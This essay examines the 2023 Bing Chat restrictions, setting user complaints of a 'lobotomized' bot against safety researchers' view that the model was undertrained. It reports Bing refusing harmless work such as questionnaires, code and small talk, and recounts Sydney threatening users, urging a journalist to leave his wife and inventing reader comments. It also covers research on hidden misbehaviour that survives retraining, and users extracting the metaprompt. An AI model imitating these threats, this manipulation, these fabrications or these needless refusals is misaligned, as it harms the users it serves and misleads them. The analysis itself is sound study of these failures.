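Microsoft kept its promise to raise the cap, which had reached 30 turns by September 2023. That month Parakhin wrote that nobody reached 30, and that he never got close even when he used Bing to research papers. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quotes his explanation that the limit now served mainly to slow down automated programs and to remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. He added that Bing could start the new conversation automatically, but this would take an extra model call and make replies slower, the same objection he had raised in February.

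### Hostile exchanges that were short

Some of the February chats do not fit Microsoft's explanation. Bing threatened Marvin von Hagen in reply to a single question, so there was very likely no earlier conversation from which it could have picked up an old topic, a tone or a mistaken label.

Bing could also start repeating itself in a short chat. A model generates each word based on the ones before it, including its own, so a pattern can take hold within a single reply, and a cap on turns does not prevent that. In the exchange about its lost memory, Bing answered one question near the start of the chat with nine sentences in a row that began "I feel sad because". Insider describes screenshots, posted by the founder of the search company Kagi, in which Bing answered a question about its sentience by writing "I am not" over and over.

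Microsoft could have pointed out that its ban on talk about the bot itself covered the subject that had set off most of the short hostile chats. Together, the ban and the turn limit dealt with far more of the known cases than either did alone. But Microsoft could hardly make this argument in public without admitting to the ban and conceding that the length of chats was only part of the problem.

Parakhin's later recollections also make it seem less likely that conversation length was the whole cause. In the 2026 interview he said that it "wasn't by accident that Sydney was Sydney", because his team had put a lot of effort into shaping its personality. They had learned from earlier experiments that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", since this drew people in. He did not say that anyone had wanted threats or insults, and Microsoft may have been sincere in February 2023 when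 it wrote of a style it "didn't intend". But a character designed to have an edge can more easily become hostile, and Microsoft did not mention in its posts to testers that month that the edge was deliberate.

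## The users' complaint that the assistant had been lobotomized

Three days after Microsoft introduced the turn limit, testers were already saying that the chatbot had been lobotomized. On 20 February, PiunikaWeb (2023) quoted one tester's tweet: "Just got access to the new Bing, but Sydney's totally been lobotomized." The tester thought the restrictions had made the bot far less usable, because a rule against talking to it in some circumstances also discourages people from talking to it in good ones.

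Journalists picked up the word "lobotomized" and applied it to different changes. Gizmodo used it for the bot's refusal to discuss its real name, MSPoweruser for its loss of personality, and TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* for banned topics and shorter conversations.

Users who said Bing had been lobotomized could mean that chats were too short for real work, that Bing refused harmless requests, that its answers were bland and evasive, or that they missed a character they had enjoyed. A tester could be glad Sydney was gone and still be annoyed that Bing wouldn't write a questionnaire.

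The users' best argument, which holds even for people who disliked Sydney, is that Microsoft restricted every chat although, by its own account, the hostile replies came from a handful of very long ones. Somebody debugging a program got the same five turns as somebody goading the bot into making threats. Microsoft announced only the turn limit, so testers discovered the other changes when requests that had worked the week before failed. In at least one case, Microsoft admitted that it had removed something useful by accident.

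### Too few turns for real work

Tangermann's *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* quotes a software developer on Reddit who found that the limits made it "difficult to fully explore complex coding issues". Suppose a programmer asks Bing for help with a crash. They use the first turn to describe the program, the second for the error message, the third for a fix that doesn't work, and the fourth for the new error it causes. On the fifth turn, Bing suggests something that nearly works. The programmer needs a sixth turn, but Bing asks for a new topic, and the model can't read the earlier conversation in the new session, so the programmer has to explain everything again.

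In *AI #1* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected the same trouble for people doing research on the web, who would lose context and have to start over. He thought the daily cap would send heavy users back to Google, and suspected it was partly meant to save money. Parakhin's remarks about scarce computing capacity make that plausible, though he was talking about longer sessions, not the daily cap.

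Another tester discussed Descartes' argument "I think, therefore I am" with the restricted bot to see whether it would apply the argument to itself. The bot claimed that Descartes had meant the argument to apply only to himself. When the tester pointed out that an encyclopedia article the bot had cited contradicted this, Bing replied that it was time for a new topic. The tester blamed a memory limit. The turn limit is a likelier cause, although the leaked rule about ending disagreements would have had the same effect.

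Jacob Aron, the news editor of New Scientist, had the same complaint. He wrote on Twitter that language models make things up, and that it is worse if you can't correct something you know to be false. When Tangermann's publication tested the restricted bot, it still agreed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took that picture in 2004.

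In Parakhin's Twitter poll, 94% of the 64 voters wanted more than 6/60. The poll's small size is not its main weakness. If 64 randomly chosen testers had voted this way, the share of all testers who wanted more would very probably have been between about 85% and 98%.

But the voters selected themselves, and a tester who asked Bing one question a day and never reached the limit had little reason to answer. If only one in a hundred testers wanted longer chats, that would be 10,000 people among a million testers, and 60 of them were enough to produce the poll's result. Voters also gave up nothing by asking for more, and Parakhin mentioned the effect on the waitlist only afterwards. The poll is good evidence that some keen users found the cap too tight and would not be satisfied with one extra turn, but it is almost no evidence of how many testers agreed.

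Microsoft, which could see feedback from all its testers, said in a 21 February post quoted by TechRadar that those who asked for longer chats wanted them partly to "search more effectively". So the demand did not come only from people who wanted to play with Sydney. Endicott, in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, credits user feedback with the increase to 6 turns per session and 60 chats per day.

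### Refusals of harmless requests

Bing's refusal to keep producing questionnaires for Parmar is the clearest case of the restrictions going further than Microsoft intended, as Parakhin acknowledged. A request for a questionnaire is harmless and has nothing to do with long chats or the bot's feelings.

A new user would probably have believed Bing when it said the job was beyond its "capability" and not complained, so we can't tell from the complaints how many abilities disappeared this way. Parmar also found that Bing would not provide links to studies, even though it is a search engine.

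Rael Hornby had a similar experience with ASCII art, which uses typed characters to make pictures. In Laptop Mag's *Bing AI was the friend I always wanted*, he describes spending over an hour, before the restrictions, trying to teach the bot to draw a cartoon rabbit. After the restrictions, it sometimes wouldn't acknowledge that it could make ASCII art.

The ban on Bing talking about itself led to other refusals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, Bing gave its closing message in response to "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" Many people would ask the first to be polite, and a new tester could sensibly ask the second.

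This ban disrupted at least one user's research, although Mowshowitz had predicted that it would only spoil people's fun and "shouldn't interfere with mundane utility", meaning everyday usefulness. A researcher on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, was using Bing to study how scientists had thought about agency in pithed frogs. An experimenter has destroyed these frogs' brains, but they can still make movements that look purposeful, such as wiping an irritant off their skin. Bing was writing a paragraph about unconscious intentions, as far as the researcher could recall, when the system shut down the conversation. The researcher wrote that such interruptions had made Bing increasingly less useful for this field.

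The request had nothing to do with Bing, but people who study animal behaviour write about intention, awareness and agency, as do people who discuss whether a chatbot has a mind. A classifier meant to detect the bot describing its own inner life could easily flag both. The researcher could not see what had triggered the shutdown, so this is only the most likely explanation.

In the same discussion, another user described asking Bing for a short story. Bing wrote several hundred words, then deleted them and said it didn't want to talk about the topic any more. The user had not been reading along, so they never found out what was wrong with the story. The researcher had lost text in the same way many times and was considering recording the screen to keep it. If Bing had refused at the start, these users would have lost only a few seconds.

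It is hard to tell how common such refusals were. Tangermann wrote that practically every query beyond simple fact-checking got the closing message, but Willison had a different experience a few days later. He asked Bing who would win a debate on AI ethics between him and another programmer, Andy Baio. Bing searched for both men, summarised their concerns about AI-generated images and suggested that they might agree more than disagree. One of the concerns looked invented, but Willison still called the bot "really good", even in its "much-reduced form". Microsoft had begun to relax the restrictions by then, so Tangermann may have used a stricter version, but he was probably still exaggerating.

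### Bland and evasive answers

Some users got answers but thought they were poor. Tangermann quotes a Reddit user who found the new replies very short "even when asked directly to answer in a complete and detailed way" and called some of them almost useless. Microsoft had probably told the model to be concise, and if so, the model apparently gave that instruction more weight than the user's request.

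Parmar wrote that Bing no longer answered questions directly and that many users had noticed a weaker personality. TechRadar reported that the chatbot seemed to be avoiding contentious issues, and concluded that Microsoft had "made Bing boring again" by removing the weirdness.

Parakhin acknowledged that making the bot more accurate could also make it dull. In a tweet that Willison quotes, he wrote that "hallucinations = creativity", meaning that the model invents false things by the same process that makes it inventive. He wrote that clamping down on hallucinations was possible but made the model "super-boring", because it either kept saying that it didn't know or only read out what was in the search results. But Microsoft had aimed its restrictions on Bing mainly at hostile replies, and Bing's mistake about the telescope gives little reason to think that they made its answers much more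 accurate.

Several of the harshest critics had apparently never used the unrestricted bot, so their verdicts deserve somewhat less weight. The tester who tweeted that Sydney had been lobotomized had only just got access. So had Aron, who wrote that Microsoft had restricted Bing "to the point of being useless". A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article, who had just received an invitation, called the bot "completely boring and useless now". The reader recalled better conversations thirty years earlier with Dr. Sbaitso, a program that imitated a psychologist.

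All three must have known the earlier Bing mainly from other people's chats, and people publish their most striking ones. An ordinary session before 17 February might have disappointed them too. Willison also got access late, after collecting many of the strangest chats on his blog, and he liked what he found.

Parmar and Hornby are better witnesses because they had used the bot before and after the change. Hornby found the restricted version sterile and almost timid, and wrote that it would "gladly run away from you at the slightest pushback". He still thought it fairly useful, and admitted that a far less argumentative bot was better to offer users.

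### The people who missed Sydney

Hornby had wanted a robot best friend since childhood. A few days into using Bing Chat, he met Sydney, which he described as curious, creative and a troll. While it was trying to draw the rabbit, it began adding personal questions to its replies, and he answered them. When it learned he was a writer, it asked to see an article, which it praised. It then offered to show him readers' comments on his articles and produced several, each with a username and a distinct voice.

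None of Hornby's articles had a comments section. When he pointed this out, the bot apologised and went back to its usual Bing manner. He tried to coax Sydney back, and it ended the conversation. Hornby called the episode "horrifyingly fascinating". When he returned a few days later, Microsoft had introduced the restrictions, and he could no longer find Sydney.

Hornby did not think Sydney was alive, but he wrote in Laptop Mag that at times a childhood dream still seemed to be coming true. He missed the chatbot's unpredictability, which reminded him of the early web. He compared the restricted Bing to a video game that gives the player 20 attempts to get past a dull assistant and talk to a virtual best friend.

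In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, written before the restrictions, Ben Thompson compared talking to Sydney to playing the video game *Hades*, in which players start again each time they die but keep some of what they have collected. He wrote in Stratechery that he had come to believe the "entire focus on facts" in the coverage of Bing was "missing the point". People who used Bing as a kind of game could hardly begin under a five-turn limit, because they needed many turns to bring the character out.

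Others campaigned for Sydney's return under the hashtag #FreeSydney. "She was a good Bing," one of them wrote, according to PiunikaWeb. A Change.org petition, *#FreeSydney* (2023), collected 1,661 signatures. It described Sydney as a "child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions" and said it was understandable that Microsoft had "gutted" such a personable bot. It asked only that the company preserve a version of Sydney because of the bot's importance to the history of AI and the internet. The petition is dated 15 February, two days before the cap, so it may refer to earlier changes to the bot or have been rewritten later.

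According to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), users posted Sydney's chats on social networks and blogs, newspapers printed more of them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. In a sense, the users preserved Sydney. For the paper, researchers had a model tell fables both in its default character and as Sydney.

Some people at Microsoft were fond of Sydney too. That spring, Kevin Scott told The Verge that employees had made Sydney merchandise and that some users had been "really irritated" when the company toned the bot down. Business Insider reports that he hoped users would soon be able to ask for Sydney.

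The new tone settings Microsoft was testing could address the complaint about bland answers, but they were unlikely to satisfy users who missed Sydney's personality. MSPoweruser reported that one user told others not to expect the old Sydney from the creative setting, which the user described as "basically a mode where it can provide creative outputs without a personality".

Nobody knows how many people felt this way. Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #18*, called the evidence anecdotal, because only a small group had access to Bing and most of them probably knew a lot about AI. He thought Microsoft could not offer hundreds of millions of people a search assistant that lied to and threatened them. But he also thought a company should perhaps rethink its approach when people find a new use for its product and object to losing it. Another reader under the Tom's Hardware article argued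 that a personality would only get in the way of a search assistant, and expected companies to build separate chatbots for people who wanted a personality.

Kevin Roose, whom Sydney had urged to leave his wife, had some sympathy with the complaint. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he wrote that Microsoft had given Bing a "lobotomy" and that none of the dozens of chatbots he had since tested came close to Sydney's spark. He didn't want Sydney back, and thought Microsoft had been right to pull it back, for the public's sake as well as the company's. But he regretted that his column had helped persuade AI companies to make their chatbots so dull, and he rejected the idea that people had to choose between a chatbot like Sydney and a dull one.

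### Claims that Sydney could suffer

Some people wanted to free Sydney for its own sake. Document Journal quotes a Reddit user who accused others of inventing sadistic scenarios for the bot and enjoying its reactions as "a form of torture porn". Another user wrote that the bot "could really be in the kind of agony it simulates when treated ...", arguing that nobody understands the roots of consciousness well enough to rule out that Bing had some sentient experience.

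The bot's own words are weak evidence that it felt anything, though nobody could rule it out. A model that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about pain or longing when a conversation leads there, as Roose's did, whether or not it feels anything. PiunikaWeb quotes a tester who reached the daily limit just after Sydney had written them a story about feeling trapped. That must have been unsettling, but a language model can write a story about a trapped narrator as easily as any other.

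It is also unclear whether lifting the restrictions would have helped Sydney. If the bot could suffer, removing them would have allowed more of the cruel scenarios that the Reddit user objected to, but the ban on discussing its feelings might have hidden its distress without relieving it.

People who thought the bot felt nothing saw the claims of sentience as a reason to keep the ban. Popular Science wrote that the ban could, in theory, reduce emotionally manipulative answers that users might mistake for early signs of sentience. The same article quotes Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, who found it funny that Microsoft had built the bot to provide answers when people just wanted to feel a connection.

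Hornby felt that connection and understood what he was talking to, but Microsoft could not assume that every user would. Someone who believes that a chatbot loves them or is in pain may trust it far too much, and Sydney made up readers' comments as fluently as it discussed its feelings. This risk is a good reason to stop a search assistant from claiming to have feelings, but it hardly justifies ending a conversation because someone asks "How are you?"

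## The safety researchers' complaint that the model needed more training

While users complained that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot too much, several AI safety researchers and writers thought the company's real mistake was releasing a model that needed more training. If they were right, the model would still write threats in some conversations, and the turn limit and the ban on Bing discussing itself only made those conversations less common.

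### Hubinger's post of 15 February

Evan Hubinger works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. On 15 February, two days before the turn limit, he published *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong. The post is mostly a collection of hostile chats, starting with the threat to von Hagen. Hubinger wrote that he was surprised "at how bad the fine-tuning done by Microsoft/OpenAI appears to be", because many of the faults were new or worse compared with ChatGPT's.

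People usually had to trick ChatGPT or ask it to play a villain before it wrote anything malicious, whereas Bing had become hostile to people who asked about a film or about its own memory.

Hubinger didn't know why Bing was worse, but he offered a "scary hypothesis" that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft had said that Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT's, so it may also have been larger. If the hypothesis was right, the problem would grow as companies built bigger models. He cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an Anthropic study he had helped write, in which larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. The study also found that more RLHF could make such statements more common, which casts doubt on the idea that Bing only needed more of it.

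The study is weak evidence for a claim about Bing, though. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #1* that expressing such a wish is very different from acting on it. A LessWrong reader also noted that the models were playing an assistant character when they answered, and they might have answered differently in another role.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the word "misaligned". He argued that a model that writes "My rules are more important than not harming you" won't necessarily harm anyone to protect its rules, and may not even know what its rules are. He thought that in most of Hubinger's examples, the model made a dramatic show of being dangerous but did little real harm.

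Hubinger replied that by "misaligned" he meant relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. By that standard he was clearly right, since no company wants its search engine to threaten customers. Other readers thought Wentworth's distinction would matter less once models could act. If software passes a model's text to a robot or a web browser as a plan, the robot or browser could carry out a threat that the model wrote while playing a part.

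Hubinger wrote his post before the restrictions existed, so he was not judging them. But a reader who commented on it worried that Microsoft would do just enough to prevent the visible failures, and compared this to a programmer who fixes a bug by adding an exception for the inputs that trigger it.

### Gwern Branwen's hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, who collected Parakhin's tweets, suggested in a comment under the same post that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 without RLHF, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues.

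Microsoft and OpenAI were allies but also potential rivals, and Branwen thought they shared as little as possible. OpenAI would therefore have been reluctant to hand over the user feedback and training software behind ChatGPT. Microsoft could have built its own, but it launched Bing Chat only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and RLHF is difficult to get right. Fine-tuning on written dialogues is much easier, and Microsoft had plenty of dialogue from its earlier chatbots. Branwen argued that an engineer with a fixed deadline would choose the easier method.

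Fine-tuning a model on dialogues makes it more likely to produce the replies in them. If the dialogues are all polite, the model learns to continue a polite conversation but never learns what to do after it has been rude. In RLHF, people rate replies that the model itself has written, so if it insults someone, the training can penalise the insult.

A model taught to chat only from sample dialogues should behave well until a conversation stops resembling them. It then falls back on the rest of its training text, including quarrels and melodramatic fiction, and each bad reply takes the conversation further from the samples. Branwen thought this explained why ChatGPT tended to recover from a strange exchange while Sydney grew wilder. He called cutting conversations short "a crude hack" to avoid the problem.

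Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a 1% chance of turning hostile at each turn and never recovers. About 5% of chats would have turned hostile by the fifth turn, and about 40% by the fiftieth. A five-turn cap would prevent most of that. But if the chatbot had been trained to recover at the next turn nine times out of ten, only about 1% of chats would be hostile at any given turn, however long they ran. The cap would then prevent very little hostility, and users could have long chats.

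Branwen added that, because Bing searched the web, Sydney might imitate the worst chats reported in the news when a user asked it about itself.

On 19 February, Willison called the comment fascinating speculation that matched some of his own suspicions, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Mowshowitz put "the bulk of the probability" on the hypothesis.

### The evidence about RLHF

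Branwen was right that the model was an early GPT-4, although he wavered when an anonymous informant told him it wasn't. Microsoft confirmed the model's identity in March, but that didn't settle how it had been trained. Branwen based his view of the training mainly on Bing's behaviour, Microsoft's description of its work, and a remark by Parakhin.

Bing repeated itself in ways that ChatGPT almost never did, as in the chat about its lost memory. Models without RLHF often repeat themselves like this, and human raters presumably dislike it, so RLHF should have made it rarer. Branwen also noticed that Bing would attempt poems without rhymes, which ChatGPT generally wouldn't, and that Bing's rhyming verse was more varied. In this too, Bing seemed closer to a model not trained to please raters.

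The hostility is weaker evidence, because Microsoft might have trained the model to play a different character. A LessWrong reader suggested at the time that Bing had been trained with RLHF toward badly chosen personality traits. Parakhin's later remark that Sydney was deliberately made edgy makes this more plausible, but it doesn't explain the repetition, which no one would have chosen.

At the launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering for responsible AI, described the tests with a simulated user that Microsoft later set out in its April guide. Branwen was struck that she never mentioned RLHF, which would have been the hardest part of the work if Microsoft had done it. He also thought a simulated user could hardly have produced thousands of harmful conversations with a model as well trained as ChatGPT.

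Branwen read too much into that. Bird said that the simulator held thousands of "potentially harmful conversations" with Bing "to see how it reacts", but she didn't say how many of these tests Bing failed. She also said that Microsoft was "partnering with OpenAI to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". RLHF is one kind of fine-tuning, so her statement doesn't rule it out, and it suggests that OpenAI gave Microsoft more help than he supposed. A launch presentation is also unlikely to list every training method.

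Parakhin made the remark on 1 March, when nearly all testers were getting a switch between chat modes. Asked what the switch changed inside the system, he answered, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." Branwen took this to mean that Microsoft had until then used models with fine-tuning but no RLHF, since Parakhin would otherwise have had little reason to mention RLHF as a change.

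The sentence can also mean that every version had been through RLHF, each in a different way. It shows that Bing was using models with RLHF by 1 March, three weeks after the launch, but not what it had used on 7 February. So by then Microsoft was no longer relying only on counters, filters and written instructions, but was also changing the models, as the researchers thought it should have done from the start.

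Parakhin had already accepted that some faults needed this kind of work. When a user showed him that Bing kept telling the same jokes, he replied that such things were not bugs his team could fix quickly and required "thorough gradual improvement of the model itself".

One part of the hypothesis fits the evidence poorly. Branwen suspected that the name Sydney came from the fine-tuning and that the model had largely invented the leaked metaprompt, but Microsoft had already confirmed the launch text. Parakhin said the real prompt would also have contained sample exchanges, so the leaks were probably incomplete, but that doesn't mean they were made up.

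### OpenAI's warning

The best evidence that the model needed more training came from a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without training it more. OpenAI's staff said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, but Microsoft went ahead. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* linked the warning to the "unhinged" chats that followed.

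If the *Journal*'s sources were right, OpenAI thought its model was unfinished, told Microsoft so, and roughly predicted what would go wrong. The sources were anonymous, and the same article described growing friction between the two companies, so people at OpenAI may have wanted to look like the careful partner. But the warning fits what happened so well that there is little reason to doubt its substance.

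Branwen called the article "further proof" that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, and wrote that his hypothesis had been confirmed. The *Journal* did not report that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, and a model can need more training because it has had no RLHF, too little, or the wrong kind. The article also supports only part of Branwen's account of the partnership. Most Microsoft employees had no access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models, but a few teams did, and one of those teams could have been working on Bing.

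There is therefore good evidence that Microsoft launched with too little training and against advice. The model probably had much less RLHF than ChatGPT, though this is unproven. Branwen's claims that it had no RLHF at all and that OpenAI had withheld what Microsoft needed remain inferences.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes a *New Yorker* investigation which found that Microsoft had released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention this to the company's board during many hours of briefing, and a board member learned of it from an employee. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

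### Karnofsky's and Marcus's readings

Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether Bing was an early sign of the AI risks he had been warning about. His main fear was that a company might train an AI by ambitious trial and error until it developed goals of its own. He doubted that this had happened to Bing and thought the bot was more likely "acting out a kind of story it's seen before".

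Karnofsky added that acting out a story could be dangerous too, but he did not think Bing was anywhere near posing a risk of global catastrophe.

He had no access to the chatbot and no inside information, but leaned towards Branwen's guess that Bing was stranger than ChatGPT because it had received less of the training that makes a chatbot polite. If so, he wrote, the problem "could be straightforward to fix". Hubinger had instead feared that such failures might resist training in larger models.

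If Bing's model had not been given RLHF, as Branwen hypothesised, its behaviour was not evidence of whether RLHF would work on a model that size. The evidence of the following weeks favoured Karnofsky. In March, OpenAI put a more thoroughly trained GPT-4 into ChatGPT. People found ways around its rules, but it did not start threatening users or declaring love to them.

Karnofsky expected Bing to become less weird, but warned that changing an AI's behaviour might "provide false reassurance". He was most disturbed that nobody could clearly explain why Bing behaved as it did. A company that doesn't know why its model misbehaves can't be sure that training has removed the cause, even if the misbehaviour stops.

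Later experiments give some support to that worry. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Evans tested several ways of correcting models that had learned bad behaviour, including further fine-tuning. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. One model, trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, behaved well in general but still had the hidden fault. The comparison with Sydney is loose, because nobody had set out to train it on harmful examples. Still, more training could have made Bing pleasant in all of Microsoft's tests without removing the hostility, which users might then have encountered.

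Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, was less sure that anyone had skipped the training. In an essay reprinted by Communications of the ACM, he went through four possibilities that Arvind Narayanan had listed. Microsoft might have released GPT-4 with no protection, found a filter too annoying in a search engine, switched the filter off on purpose to learn what would go wrong, or believed that written instructions to the model would be enough.

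Marcus added a fifth possibility, that Microsoft had tried to reuse the RLHF from an older model on the new one and it hadn't worked. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can be brittle, and he gave the example of a DeepMind program that set records on Atari games but broke down after minor changes, such as moving the paddle up a few pixels in *Breakout*.

No direct evidence supports this, and Bing would have looked much the same to its users whether RLHF was missing or had failed. The difference matters because Microsoft could go back and do a known step it had skipped, but if the step had failed, companies might have to repeat it for every new model, and no one could assume that an update was as safe as the previous version. Marcus concluded that companies would end up testing each version on the public, which regulators don't allow with new medicines, and he wanted Congress to find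 out what had gone wrong.

### Whether only the public could have found the problem

In its defense, Microsoft claimed that only a public preview could have revealed the problem. Parakhin called the hostility "a genuine surprise", because his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and the usual concerns of responsible AI. A LessWrong reader similarly defended the release, arguing that people found Bing useful, that it posed very little danger, and that companies run limited previews so that a small group can find the faults.

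Mowshowitz accepted part of the argument, since no group of paid testers can match the whole internet, but he thought Microsoft could have tested far better. Branwen was harsher. People had been publishing ways to get ChatGPT past its rules for more than two months, and he thought anyone launching a similar product should have expected the same attacks. He doubted that ordinary users in India and Indonesia were much of a substitute for people who specialised in them.

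Microsoft weakened its own case when it told Semafor that insights from the Indian tests had "helped to inform" its work on the new Bing. If the tests were good enough to learn from, Gupta's complaint should have reached the team. OpenAI's warning is more damaging because OpenAI foresaw bizarre responses from that model without a million testers, even if it couldn't have guessed that the model would tell a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft therefore had reason to expect a problem before the preview revealed the details and, probably, how bad it was.

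### How this complaint differs from the users'

The researchers thought Microsoft's fix was too shallow, while users thought it removed too much. Both can be true of the turn limit, which stopped a programmer in the middle of a debugging session and did nothing to make the model less likely to threaten someone on the first turn.

They disagreed about the remedy, though. In a thread on OpenAI's forum that shared Hubinger's title, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a user wrote that Bing's problem was not so much misalignment as that "it has not yet been 'lobotomized'". Other people were using the word for Microsoft's restrictions, but this user meant the extensive training that had made ChatGPT socially acceptable, which the researchers wanted Microsoft to do.

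More training would have given people who loved Sydney even less hope of getting the character back, because a turn limit leaves it in the model and RLHF might have removed it. Even Branwen, who thought Bing needed RLHF, compared ChatGPT, which had been trained with it, to "a slavish bureaucrat". But people who wanted help with their code might have benefited. Branwen expected a properly trained GPT-4 to be much better at programming and legal work than the Bing of February, and Microsoft would have had less reason to limit conversations to five turns.

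## What the restrictions changed in the assistant and what they left in place

The safety researchers wanted Microsoft to train the model further, while many users talked as if the company had already tampered with it. The closest equivalent of a lobotomy in a chatbot would be a change to the model's weights. But Microsoft could also have restricted the assistant without changing the weights, by ending chats early, giving the model stricter instructions or withholding some of its replies. Users could not easily tell the difference, because a bot that has lost the ability to write questionnaires and a bot whose instructions discourage long answers may both reply that they can't write one.

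Microsoft could restore what users missed by loosening the restrictions, provided the model itself was unchanged. If the model had become worse, Microsoft would have had to repair it or go back to the old one, which had threatened users.

### Four kinds of change

The table compares the four changes that could explain the complaints.

| Change | What a user would notice | Would the loss spread to unrelated tasks? | How fast could Microsoft undo it? |
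|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sessions | Long tasks break off, and the bot can't read the earlier turns | No, if the task fits within the limit | At once, by changing a number |
| New metaprompt | Refusals, short answers, early endings | Possibly, because the model reads the instructions before every reply | Within days, by replacing the text |
| Stricter classifiers | Text that vanishes, or a stock message in its place | Mainly to harmless text that resembles the forbidden kind | Within days by loosening them, longer by retraining them |
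| Changed weights | Different or worse answers, even at the start of a harmless chat | Possibly to any task | Quickly by restoring the old model with its faults, much more slowly by repairing the new one |

A turn limit affects single answers least. Someone who asks Bing for the capital of Mongolia gets the same reply with or without the cap. The limit was also easy to loosen. Microsoft raised the session limit after four days, and Willison noted that by 24 February it had doubled the original daily allowance to 100.

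Instructions can do more harm, because the model applies them to tasks their author never considered. An instruction to be brief, for example, may lead to more wrong answers. A language model does much of its working in the text it writes, so it is more likely to get the length of a train journey right if it first writes out each leg and each wait than if the metaprompt pushes it to give the total straight away. The weights are the same in both cases, but the user has a less capable assistant, so the distinction between a worse model and a more restricted one is less clear than it sounds.

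A classifier that filters talk about a chatbot's inner life may mistakenly block a paragraph about intention in frogs, but it should not affect a request for a spreadsheet formula. Microsoft can loosen such a filter quickly by requiring it to be more certain before it blocks anything. Getting it to distinguish discussions of frogs from discussions of chatbots requires more training on new examples.

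Changes to a model's weights are harder for users to recognise than other kinds of restriction. A model uses largely the same weights for everything it writes, so training that discourages threats can also alter the code or poems it produces. A user might get a duller poem in the first reply of a new session, with no refusal or stock message to suggest why.

### What the known facts fit

Microsoft imposed the restrictions two days after its first-week post. Engineers can fine-tune a model in two days, but they would also have had to test the new model on everything a search assistant does. Parakhin told a user around that time that his team could not quickly fix faults in the model itself. The timing therefore suggests that Microsoft used the other three changes, though it doesn't rule out new weights.

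The abilities that returned are better evidence. Parakhin traced the lost questionnaires to an instruction to be concise. On 28 February he announced version 96 of Bing Chat. Neowin's *Microsoft rolls out Bing Chat v96 with less "hallucination in answers"* (2023) quotes his promise of a "significant reduction" in cases where Bing refused to reply "for no apparent reason". According to gHacks, Bing now refused fewer topics but still would not discuss feelings.

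Search Engine Roundtable quotes Parakhin's promise that Prompt v98, the metaprompt that followed in April, would bring far fewer cases in which Bing "refuses to create something (write code, for example)". If editing a model's instructions is enough to make it write code again, the ability was still in its weights. The announcement also shows that, nearly seven weeks after the first restrictions, Bing was still refusing ordinary work that it could do.

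Parakhin was announcing what users should see, not reporting a measurement. Version 96 also arrived within about a day of new models, which may have caused some of the changes attributed to its instructions. Prompt v98 is better evidence of what the instructions did, because Parakhin described it only as a prompt.

A LessWrong user who had extracted the metaprompt many times reported that its text had changed when Microsoft updated Bing a few days earlier. This gives some independent support to the idea that Microsoft was steering the bot by rewriting its instructions, though it doesn't prove that the change caused any particular refusal.

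The short story that Bing deleted partway through is even clearer evidence, because the model was able to write the text before something in the system rejected it.

On 1 March, new tone modes brought differently trained models to nearly all testers. From then on, a user who found Bing worse than in early February might well have been using a model with different weights. The restrictions outside the model also remained. Gizmodo's *'Dance, Bing, Dance'* reported that Microsoft still strongly restricted the replies, even in the mode meant to restore some of the bot's personality.

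The turn limit, the instructions and the classifiers can explain all the specific losses that users documented in the second half of February. Microsoft never said that it had left the model's weights unchanged, and a small change to them could have gone unnoticed among the other changes.

### The missing before-and-after test

To find out whether Bing had become less capable, someone would have had to give it the same tasks before and after 17 February, in new sessions, and mark the answers by the same rules. The tasks would need answers that anyone could check. A LessWrong user comparing Bing with ChatGPT gave more weight to questions about opening hours, prime numbers and the cities closest to London than to creative writing, because it was easier to judge whether the answers were right. The tester would also have to count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a model that declines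 to do a sum may still be able to do it.

Testing whether the restrictions made Bing less accurate would take many questions. Suppose Bing had answered 80% of 200 questions correctly before the restrictions and 75% afterwards. Even if nothing had changed, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. With 2,000 questions, it would do so very rarely. But at 50 turns a day, one tester would have needed 40 days to ask 2,000 questions, and Microsoft was changing the bot throughout that time. The tester would also have had to collect the first set of answers before knowing that Microsoft would restrict the bot.

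Microsoft's guide, the press reports and the users' complaints contain no such test. Parmar compared Bing before and after the update, but only on one task, questionnaires. In March, Mok asked each of the three modes five basic questions for *Bing's AI chatbot now has three different conversation styles* and found their tones "pretty inconsistent". The questions were fixed, but Mok compared the modes only with one another, not with the Bing of early February.

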